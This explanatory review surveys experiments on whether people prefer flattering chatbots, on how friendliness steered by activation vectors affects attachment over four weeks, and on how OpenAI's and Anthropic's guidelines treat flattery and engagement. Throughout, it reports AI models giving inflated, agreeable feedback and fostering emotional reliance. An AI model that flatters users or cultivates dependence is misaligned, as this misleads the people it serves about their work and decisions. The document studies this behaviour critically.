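To find out whether people want more flattery than they already get, researchers have to compare a flattering assistant with an ordinary one. Naveed and Fain did this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were flattering to different degrees. Two hundred people each used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

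People who used the accuracy-first assistant rated it an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust on five-point scales, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 among those who used the default. After adjustment for differences between participants, the accuracy-first version scored lower than the default by large margins of 0.78 points on respect, 0.64 on satisfaction and 0.52 on trust. Neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the default on any of these three measures.

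With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from extra flattery. The topics also gave the accuracy-first assistant little chance to show its accuracy. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, that assistant ended up correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default. But a question like whether everyone should work four days a week has no correct answer, so participants met with disagreement and got little benefit from the assistant's accuracy.

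The default may also have been so flattering already that the flattering versions could add little. Naveed and Fain compared the feedback each version gave on a piece of work with and without the user saying "I wrote" it. Leaving out ties, the default's feedback was more positive with the claim 79.5% of the time, compared with about 81% for the flattering versions and 64.4% for the accuracy-first version. If the claim made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. Ruth, who shows the chatbot her own job applications, would therefore get inflated feedback from the default, and switching to a flattering version would barely change it.

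In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a much larger test. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then chatted with an AI for a few minutes, and for others they decided without one.

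The researchers designed the ordinary assistant to imitate consumer chatbots. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. The researchers instructed the more flattering version to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it, which raised the share to 77%. After each chat, participants rated the assistant and said whether they wanted the same assistant or a different one for a future conversation.

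| Measure | Effect of extra flattery | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | −0.07 | Strong (p < 0.01) |
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | −0.03 | Moderate (p < 0.05) |
| Share choosing the same assistant again | −1.5 percentage points, from about 65% | Weak (p < 0.10) |

The effects are tiny. A fall of 0.07 is equivalent to one person in 15 giving a rating one point lower. Participants cared more about which model they were using, choosing GPT-5.2 again about 5 percentage points more often than the older GPT-4o.

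The result is weak evidence that people dislike extra flattery and good evidence that they don't strongly want it in this setting. Based on the reported margin of error, extra flattery probably reduced the rate at which people chose the assistant again by between 0 and about 3 percentage points. An experiment with about 10,000 chats should have detected a strong preference for extra flattery.

### Whether flattering advice pushes people apart

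Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether flattery leads people to more extreme decisions. For example, someone inclined to give a stranger most of her money might give even more after an agreeable chatbot praises her generosity, while someone inclined to keep it might keep it all. The researchers compared the average choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions.

Without AI, those averages were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary assistant reduced the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, even though most of its arguments supported what the person already thought. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 decisions, and in 10 the reduction was at least marginally significant. Only one decision, about how much to pay for coffee, showed a marginally significant increase. The more flattering assistant removed most of the benefit, leaving the gap about the same as without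 AI.

Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted a worse result, in which AI advice would widen the gap.

A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, since some questions, such as how much to give a stranger, have no correct answer. On questions that did have one, people's errors also shrank, by 0.12 standard deviations, which suggests that the assistant gave people useful information along with the agreement.

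Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people allow for flattery when they know to expect it. If Ruth knows that about 62% of the arguments her chatbot gives normally favour any plan, she'll take an evenly balanced reply as a sign that her plan is bad. But if the company makes the chatbot more flattering without telling her, she'll mistake a 77% favourable reply for unusually strong support. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less often.

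People may be worse at making this allowance when the subject is themselves. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair". Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery could do more harm in conflicts between groups and in politics. They point out that Cheng's experiments had no group that decided without AI. The experiments therefore show that people are less willing to apologise after flattery than after disapproval, but not that a flattering chatbot leaves them worse off than no chatbot.

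### Agreement up to a point

The findings on preference fit together fairly well when the assistants are arranged by how agreeable they were.

| Study | Less agreeable assistant | More agreeable assistant | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproves of the user's conduct | Endorses it about as often as commercial models | More agreeable |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Neutral, with affirmation removed, or challenging | Supports the user's views | More agreeable, by a small majority |
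| Naveed and Fain | Puts accuracy first | Default | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Default | Flattering, in two strengths | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Imitates consumer chatbots | Encourages the user's leaning | Less agreeable, very slightly |

People liked an agreeable assistant better than a disapproving or detached one, but making an already agreeable assistant more agreeable did not increase its appeal. A single preference can produce both results. Suppose, for illustration, that agreeableness, a, runs from 0 to 10 and a user's rating is 5 − 0.1(a − 6)². A disapproving assistant at 1 gets 2.5, an ordinary one at 5 gets 4.9, and a very flattering one at 8 gets 4.6. Researchers will find that flattery raises ratings by 2.1 points if they compare the flattering assistant with the disapproving one, but lowers them by 0.3 if they compare it with the ordinary one.

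The subject of the conversation probably also matters. In many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, participants could earn a bonus for a good answer, so an assistant that only cheered them on could cost them money. After a quarrel with a friend, feeling supported may be much of what a person wants. People might therefore prefer an assistant that agrees with them more about personal conflicts than about investments. None of these experiments tested this, because the ones about personal conflicts had no version more flattering than an ordinary chatbot.

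It seems less important that Conlon and Schwardmann attached consequences to participants' choices. The consequences were slight, since only 1% of participants had one of their choices carried out, and it only determined which assistant they talked to in one more short chat. More importantly, participants' ratings of usefulness and enjoyment also fell, even though the ratings had no consequences. If people praised flattery in surveys but avoided it when something was at stake, those ratings should have risen.

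These averages, like the result of OpenAI's A/B test, could also hide disagreement between users. If 40% of people liked the extra flattery by 0.3 points and 60% disliked it by the same amount, the average would fall by 0.06, about what Conlon and Schwardmann found for usefulness. So "users want agreement only up to a point" may be true on average without holding for a large minority. The experiment with three styles suggests tastes do differ this much, since each style had supporters.

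### Whether people dislike candour or the way it sounds

If people disliked only the tone of candid replies, a company could keep the criticism and make it friendlier. Cheng and colleagues came closest to testing this. In the experiment with 804 people, they wrote both the flattering and the disapproving replies in two styles, one warm and human-like, the other neutral and machine-like. The warmer style didn't significantly change people's ratings of quality, their trust in the AI's ability or their stated intention to return. It also didn't significantly reduce flattery's advantage on those measures.

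The exception was trust in the AI's integrity, where flattery had a smaller advantage when the replies were warm. A warm manner may make a critical AI seem more honest, or a flattering one less honest, but it didn't stop people from preferring approval to disapproval.

But a warm style is only one part of good delivery. An informal, emotional reply can still tell someone flatly that they behaved badly. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) scores replies for how receptive they are to another person's view. Phrases such as "you're wrong" lower the score much more than softer contrasts such as "another view is". A chatbot could use either phrase to introduce the same objection, and Cheng's comparison of styles wasn't designed to separate them.

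Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their experiment can't separate dislike of disagreement from dislike of brusqueness either. They instructed the accuracy-first assistant to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point, but instructed the flattering versions to be warm.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied agreement and praise separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either adopted the person's opinion or continued to give both sides, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

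| | Complimentary tone | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the user's opinion | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Gives both sides | 4.03 | 3.71 |

Participants found agreement less authentic when it came with praise than when it didn't. Sun and Wang estimate that these impressions affected how much people trusted the chatbot. Among participants who got both praise and agreement, 26 were sceptical in their written comments, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". By contrast, one person whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone decided that it did so because "I was making good points".

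This makes plain-spoken agreement a greater risk than obvious flattery, because people are less likely to notice it. An instruction like Ruth's "no praise" could make things worse if the chatbot stopped complimenting her but still agreed that weak applications were ready to send, because she would lose the clue that it was telling her what she wanted to hear.

The evidence for this is fairly thin, though. The interaction between praise and agreement was only modestly significant (p = 0.033). Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and the neutral one 4.81. People may also care less about whether a chatbot agrees with them about cars than about whether it takes their side in a quarrel.

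*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) also found that people react differently to different kinds of flattery. Participants read other people's conversations with chatbots and rated the chatbots' behaviour. They were less inclined to trust or use chatbots that seemed obsequious (correlations of about −0.2 to −0.3) and more inclined to trust or use those that seemed excited (about 0.25 to 0.3). Uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with trust or willingness to use the chatbot. But the chatbots were agreeing with someone else, and people who are indifferent to that might still enjoy a chatbot agreeing with them.

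Enjoyment and persuasion seem to have different causes, which is the most hopeful evidence for better delivery. In the political experiments, people enjoyed the flattering chatbots because of the validation, but their views became more extreme because the chatbots gave one-sided facts. A chatbot could therefore acknowledge why someone holds a view and still present the evidence against it. Some of Sun and Wang's participants liked this combination, including one who said the chatbot "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints".

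Validation may make criticism more pleasant without making it more effective. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that supportive arguments helped people accept opposing ones, although the evidence was only a correlation within the study's chats.

Some of the dislike of candour seems to be dislike of the message itself, since warmth did little to remove it in Cheng's experiment. But participants there were told that they had behaved badly towards someone. Criticism of a cover letter is much less personal, and Ruth asked for it. None of these experiments ran the most direct test of her case, which would be to recruit people who had requested bluntness and compare how they rated replies that followed the request with replies that ignored it.

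### Whether markets reward more flattery

Cheng and colleagues argue that because people prefer and trust flattering models, developers have little reason to reduce flattery, and market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that market forces aren't pushing towards more flattery. Both could be right if companies have already reached roughly the level of agreement that users like best. Making a chatbot much more candid would then lead to worse ratings, as it did for the accuracy-first assistant, and making it more flattering would gain the company nothing, so flattery would stay about where it is.

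To see whether chatbots are becoming more flattering, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the main models on the market in September 2026. Each message described one of the 30 decisions and said which way the user was leaning. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the flattering one. Sycophancy showed no significant trend among models released since 2024.

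This is useful evidence about models' default behaviour, but it covers only their first replies to questions about economic decisions. It provides little evidence of how they respond after a user has complained about her sister for an hour. It also counts every model equally, however many people use it. A flat trend doesn't show whether the market rewards flattery, because companies may have been resisting pressure to flatter users. OpenAI, for example, began penalising sycophancy in training after the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

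That update's better result in OpenAI's A/B test is the best opposing evidence because, unlike the experiments, the test measured whether real users came back. But the update differed from the old version in other ways, so users may have come back for reasons other than flattery. The experiments changed only the instructions, but their participants were paid volunteers in short conversations.

If a minority of users wants more flattery than the default provides, a company can also offer a more flattering personality as an option and keep those customers without annoying the rest. The company could then profit from the extra flattery even if the average user would never choose it.

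## A four-week trial of friendly and formal chatbots

Most of the experiments on flattery took place in a single session, so they couldn't show whether people's preferences would last. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had people talk to the same chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how relationship-seeking the chatbot was, meaning how much it behaved as if it were trying to build a personal bond, and tracked how much people enjoyed it and how attached they became.

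### Setting the tone with a steering vector

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations to push the model's behaviour in a particular direction. If h is the activations at one layer and v is the vector, the next layer receives

h + λv

where λ is the strength. A positive λ strengthens the trait, a negative λ produces its opposite, and zero leaves the model as it was.

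Kirk and colleagues found v using about 16,000 training examples, each with two replies to the same message. One reply was relationship-seeking, so it might contain jokes, expressions of feeling, claims of personal experience or interest in the user's life. The other contained none of these. Training adjusted v until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely.

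They applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. They mainly compared the two positive strengths, called "friendly" here, with the two negative ones, called "formal". In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the chatbot as steadily more relationship-seeking as the strength rose, with little loss of coherence.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different manner, such as "act more like a tool", models given written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale. Steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points, although the researchers tested them at strengths of ±1.5, beyond those used in the trial.

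Increasing the vector's strength from −1.5 to 1.5 also raised scores on tests of sycophancy from 36.9% to 88.6%. The friendly chatbots were therefore probably more agreeable as well as warmer, and the trial can't fully separate the effects of the two.

### The two trials

The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the population by age, gender and race. Each person was asked to have 20 conversations of five to ten minutes with one version of the chatbot, and about 90% stayed to the end. The researchers also randomly decided whether each person would discuss personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot would remember earlier conversations. Memory made no difference to how much people liked the chatbot.

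A second trial gave 1,506 other people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later. The researchers recruited for both trials from the same pool but didn't randomly assign people to one or the other, so differences between the trials are weaker evidence than differences within each one.

The table compares the friendly versions with the formal ones. All figures are points on scales from 0 to 100.

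| Measure | Friendly compared with formal |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Positive mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
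| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |

The last row shows a surprising effect of changing the chatbot's manner. After a month with a friendly chatbot, participants were slightly more inclined to think AI was conscious, though most still didn't think it was. A single session had no such effect.

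### How first impressions compared with later ones

In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones. By the twentieth, the gap was down to 4 points. Habituation, or people getting used to the friendliness, explains only about half of this change. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3.2 points over the month, while ratings of the formal versions rose by 0.19 points a session, or about 3.6 points over the month.

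The friendly versions were still ahead at the end. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the formal versions would have caught up about 11 sessions later, but the trial can't show whether that would have happened.

Developers usually train chatbots on judgements of single replies or short conversations. In this trial, developers using such judgements would have chosen the version people still preferred a month later, but would have overestimated its lead almost threefold. A typical A/B test wouldn't have corrected this, because the same trends imply that the friendly versions would still have led by nearly 8 points after ten sessions, or two weeks of weekdays.

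People never found the friendly versions more helpful, and that judgement hardly changed over the month. If Ruth's experience were similar, a friendly chatbot would make reviewing her job applications more pleasant at first, but it wouldn't seem any more useful.

The choice of topic had a similar effect. Personal conversations were 2.6 points more engaging than policy debates in the first session, but that advantage disappeared over the month. On average, people also found personal conversations 4.3 points less helpful than policy debates.

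### Why moderate friendliness scored highest

People rated the chatbot most engaging at a strength of 0.5, and less so at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. People may enjoy a chatbot that makes a joke, but one that describes its own past or gushes with emotion goes beyond what they expect from a machine. The lower rating at 1 doesn't seem to be due to worse writing, because the preliminary study found little loss of coherence. But the trial didn't test which behaviours put people off, and it used only five strengths, so the most engaging strength could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

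Chatbots have been moving towards this level. The researchers used a language model to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a strength of 0.28. A developer who started there and followed users' ratings would make its chatbot only somewhat friendlier.

Attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship also peaked at around 0.5. Users' dislike of excessive friendliness therefore offers little protection against attachment, because a company that chose the most likeable chatbot would end up with one close to the chatbot people became most attached to.

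### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a person can have one without the other, as when a smoker craves cigarettes he barely enjoys.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot. To measure wanting, they asked people once a week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This sadness, which they call separation distress, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and rose faster with friendlier versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.

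Growing attachment can be healthy, as in a good marriage, where the excitement fades but the couple come to understand each other better. But in the trial, people's sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and it fell faster with friendlier versions of the chatbot.

The researchers then sorted people by whether their own liking and wanting had risen or fallen.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of people |
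|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

The paper describes the last row as showing signals of dependency. The 23% is easy to misread because it includes people who used the formal versions. The sorting also depended only on the direction of each trend, not its size, so a person could be placed in that row for enjoying the chats very slightly less and feeling a little sad on the last day.

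Wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both. The actual share was 23%, which means that liking and wanting tended to move together. The 23% therefore isn't evidence on its own that chatbots make liking and wanting diverge.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a formal one, one additional person wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Combined with the paper's odds ratio, this implies that roughly 25% of people showed this pattern with the friendly versions and 21% with the formal ones. Most of those who showed it with a friendly chatbot would probably have shown it with a formal one too. The difference was only modestly significant (one-sided p = 0.025).

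The effect was larger when people also talked about personal matters, as users of companion apps do. Discussing personal matters with a friendly chatbot produced one more case for every 11 people than discussing policy with a formal one (about 27% against 18%). That result is much less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.002).

Before the trials, participants also described their ideal assistant, including how warm and human-like it should be. About 44% were sceptical of human-like AI and 56% were enthusiastic. Adjusting for this difference in attitude didn't change the main results. Ruth would probably have been a sceptic, so for her case it would be most useful to know whether sceptics also grew attached to the friendly versions they hadn't wanted.

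### The optional goodbye

People may exaggerate their feelings in a survey, so the researchers added a behavioural test. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would be shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. The pay was the same either way, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money.

In the four-week trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot. They had averaged 65.6 out of 100 for sadness at parting, compared with 35.9 for those who left without saying goodbye, so the choice seems to partly reflect attachment.

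Goodbyes were most common with the moderately friendly version, but they were also common with the coldest one, so the friendly and formal versions didn't differ significantly overall. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the others. Perhaps some of them had hoped it would respond more warmly to a goodbye.

People might also say goodbye out of politeness, but polite people should do so after one conversation too. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that about 28% of people said goodbye after one session. Politeness may explain many of those goodbyes, and attachment may explain some of the additional ones after a month. But this comparison is between the two trials, and some of the people least interested in continuing had dropped out of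 the longer one by the end.

### No measurable benefit to wellbeing

Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires about depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The friendly versions made no detectable difference to either. The margins of error rule out a benefit or harm larger than about 0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.1 for social health, both small effects.

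People did feel better right after talking to a friendly version, but this effect also shrank over the month. A company that asked users how they felt at the end of a chat would have recorded an improvement that did not appear in their general wellbeing.

Participants who spent the month discussing personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. The policy group had improved relative to people who had only one session, while the personal group was about the same. The personal conversations may therefore have failed to help rather than done harm, but this again relies on comparing the two trials.

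### Whether attachment would bring people back

Over the trial, participants' enjoyment of the friendly versions faded while their attachment to them grew. If attachment makes people return, a company that counts return visits measures attachment as well as value. This would also be a problem for methods that infer value from later visits, because they assume that impulse fades faster than value.

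The trial couldn't test whether attachment brings people back, because the researchers scheduled the chats and paid participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week. Compulsory daily chats may also have made friendliness lose its appeal faster than normal use would. People who open a chatbot only when they want company might enjoy it for much longer.

Sadness at parting is also an imperfect measure of wanting. People can be sad to finish a novel without wanting to read it again. A Harvard summary of research on AI companions lists four signs of attachment, and distress at separation is only one of them. The others are wanting to stay close, seeking comfort, and feeling secure enough in the relationship to cope elsewhere. The trial's measure of reliance included wishing to talk to the chatbot between sessions, which is closer to wanting. Friendliness raised reliance by less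 than half as much as it raised sadness.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a smaller trial that did check whether people had formed a habit once the scheduled use ended. For 21 days, 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming.

The model matters too. Llama-3.1-70B was much smaller than the leading models of its time, and chatbots have improved a great deal since. A more capable one might stay interesting for longer because it has more to offer, or it might create stronger attachment, but we can't tell from this trial.

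### Other trials lasting weeks or months

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a trial of the same length run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in, though this is only a correlation.

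The lack of an effect on loneliness fits the results of Kirk and colleagues, but the lack of an effect on emotional dependence fits less well with the attachment they found. One possible reason is sample size, since differences smaller than roughly 0.2 standard deviations would be easy to miss with three equal groups of about 327 people. An engaging voice may also be a weaker treatment than a chatbot that claims to have feelings.

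*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week trial that split 1,364 people between a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one and none at all. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. People felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot, whereas participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt less understood as the weeks passed. Perhaps people tire of a chatty manner sooner than of someone taking their side, but the trials also used different models and topics, which could also explain the difference.

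The flattered group also became less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with other people. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. If users like the chatbot partly because it makes other people seem less understanding, more frequent use would be weak evidence that it helps them.

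In a much larger experiment in France, described in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with any AI tool they chose, while the rest carried on as usual. After 28 days, the conversations had made participants lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and they ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the experiment had 12,365 participants and that those assigned to the conversations enjoyed them.

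This is consistent with the finding that friendliness had no effect on wellbeing, because everyone in that comparison used a chatbot. It suggests that people can enjoy conversations that leave them worse off. But the comparison group had no daily task, so the harm may have come from dwelling on personal problems every day, with or without an AI. One of the researchers told Osmonbekov that the conversations might sometimes prolong rumination.

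UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a smaller trial that assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took AI away instead, paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day break, the two-week break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and led people to see more of others in person, but it didn't change their broader wellbeing. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked the AI.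 Since 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, a formal personality wouldn't necessarily prevent this kind of loneliness.

Two weeks after the experiment, people who had taken the longer break reported using AI less than the others did. Among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in actual use was small and not significant. Those who took the longer break may have cut down on other assistants, or they may have overestimated how much they had changed their habits.

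The evidence over longer periods is less clear. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months without assigning anyone to use a chatbot. People who increased their use of social chatbots later became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, increased use did not significantly predict feeling less connected, but people who felt less connected turned to chatbots more.

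## What companies and lawmakers say a chatbot's personality should aim for

People in several of these trials enjoyed conversations that did them little good, so developers have to decide how much that enjoyment should count. Some have published their answers in documents like OpenAI's Model Spec. According to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026), developers around the world have begun to write these documents with little independent guidance.

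A chatbot that followed OpenAI's or Anthropic's documents would be blunt with Ruth, as she asked, even though she seems to enjoy praise. The documents are much less clear about what the companies may do with her ratings and visits when they train their next models.

### What OpenAI says it measures

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for than about clicks or time spent. It says its goal isn't to hold people's attention, and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But the company also tracks whether people return each day, week or month.

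Those measures can conflict. If blunt criticism helps Ruth get a job within a fortnight, she has done what she came for and may stop opening ChatGPT, whereas if it praises her weak applications, she may still be visiting three months later. OpenAI's answer is that people who get real help will want more of it and eventually subscribe. That must often be true, but in its statement OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't explain how it would find out whether someone did what they came for. Return visits are easy to count, and they were the measure OpenAI set a target for that October.

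The statement also announced two changes meant to protect users' longer-term interests. One was a reminder during long sessions that would ask whether it was a good time for a break, with the buttons "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Users can continue with one tap, so the reminder is weaker than the time limits that people set for themselves in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues.

The other change goes further. If someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think it through instead of giving an answer. This overrides what the user asked for, and probably what they would have rated highly. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, people who asked "what should I do?" rarely objected to being told.

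### How the Model Spec ranks instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec assigns each instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. The October 2025 edition has five levels (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Where the instructions come from | Can a user override them? |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | No |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or messages to the model | No |
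| Developer | A company building on OpenAI's models, or defaults in the Spec | No |
| User | The user, or defaults in the Spec | Yes, by saying so |
| Guideline | Weaker defaults in the Spec | Yes, even without saying so |

The last two rows matter most for Ruth. The model can set aside a guideline because of context or the user's history, but it can set aside a user-level default only if the user explicitly tells it to. Ruth did that when she wrote "no praise, be blunt." Her apparent fondness for compliments is only history, so it could make the default tone warmer if she had written nothing, but it can't override her instruction.

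Under the Spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. If Ruth writes "be blunt" on Sunday and "say something nice about it first" on Wednesday, the model should say something nice first. This makes sense if Ruth has learned something since Sunday, but it also lets her give in to a momentary wish for comfort.

If she used a recruitment firm's app and the firm had told the model to always encourage applicants, the firm's instruction would also outrank hers.

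### What changed in October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes faithfulness the foundation, meaning that models should serve what people value, within OpenAI's limits, and treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what that is. An instruction is therefore both a command and fallible evidence of what someone wants.

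Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the Spec saying that a model fails people if it "optimizes for immediate approval" and risks paternalism if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Instead, the model should consider how the user might respond to more information or more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can mention that they might regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

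Suppose ChatGPT remembers several chats in which Ruth cheered up after a compliment. According to Mowshowitz, the new guidance is that the model should use such history to adjust its replies without overgeneralising or overriding the details of a request. So it should stay blunt with Ruth. If she wrote that she was thinking of giving up on applications, it could ask whether bluntness was still helping and follow her answer.

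Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The angry email has this problem, since most people would be glad of a warning and the anger will probably pass. Ruth's case is harder because both of her wishes may last for years.

In February 2025, OpenAI described the default style as warm, empathetic and helpful. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new edition drops most of the detailed style guidance and says that style should adapt to what people prefer. Many users never write an instruction about tone, so the model has to infer their preferences from how they behave, and someone who reacts well to compliments will probably get more of them.

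The Spec is stricter about substance. The model should approach questions objectively unless the user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and it shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks people want to hear. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) connects this rule with growing criticism of flattery. The February 2025 edition had already said that someone who asks for a critique should get a "firm sounding board", not "a sponge that doles out praise".

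These rules let a chatbot adjust the tone of a review for a user who likes praise, but not the verdict. That limit is reasonable, though GPT-5.1's reply about the spilled coffee exceeded it.

OpenAI is firmer about emotional reliance. In October 2025, it added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the chatbot, even if the user sees the chatbot as a companion. The section is at the root level, so a user can't switch it off by asking. Here OpenAI puts its view of people's longer-term interest ahead of both what they request and what they use.

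In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it doesn't want a model to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. So OpenAI makes a few paternalistic decisions publicly and in advance, and the model is supposed to leave the rest to the user.

All of this concerns how a model uses what it can see in a conversation, including memories. Ruth's thumbs-up normally goes to OpenAI rather than to the model, and may become part of a reward signal. Telling a model not to seek approval doesn't settle how much users' approval should count in its training. In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback after the flattering GPT-4o update, but it didn't describe the change.

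### What Anthropic's constitution asks of Claude

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action, and the difference shows in how the constitution treats engagement. It says that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, and that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to do this. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend who cares about us is. We return to such a friend because they do us good, not because we feel compelled to.

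The constitution tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. It also rules out white lies, so Claude should be tactful about a dull cover letter but shouldn't call it exciting to spare someone's feelings.

This document lets users ask for blunt or harsh feedback, so Ruth's request is an easy case. Her request would still stand if she enjoyed praise.

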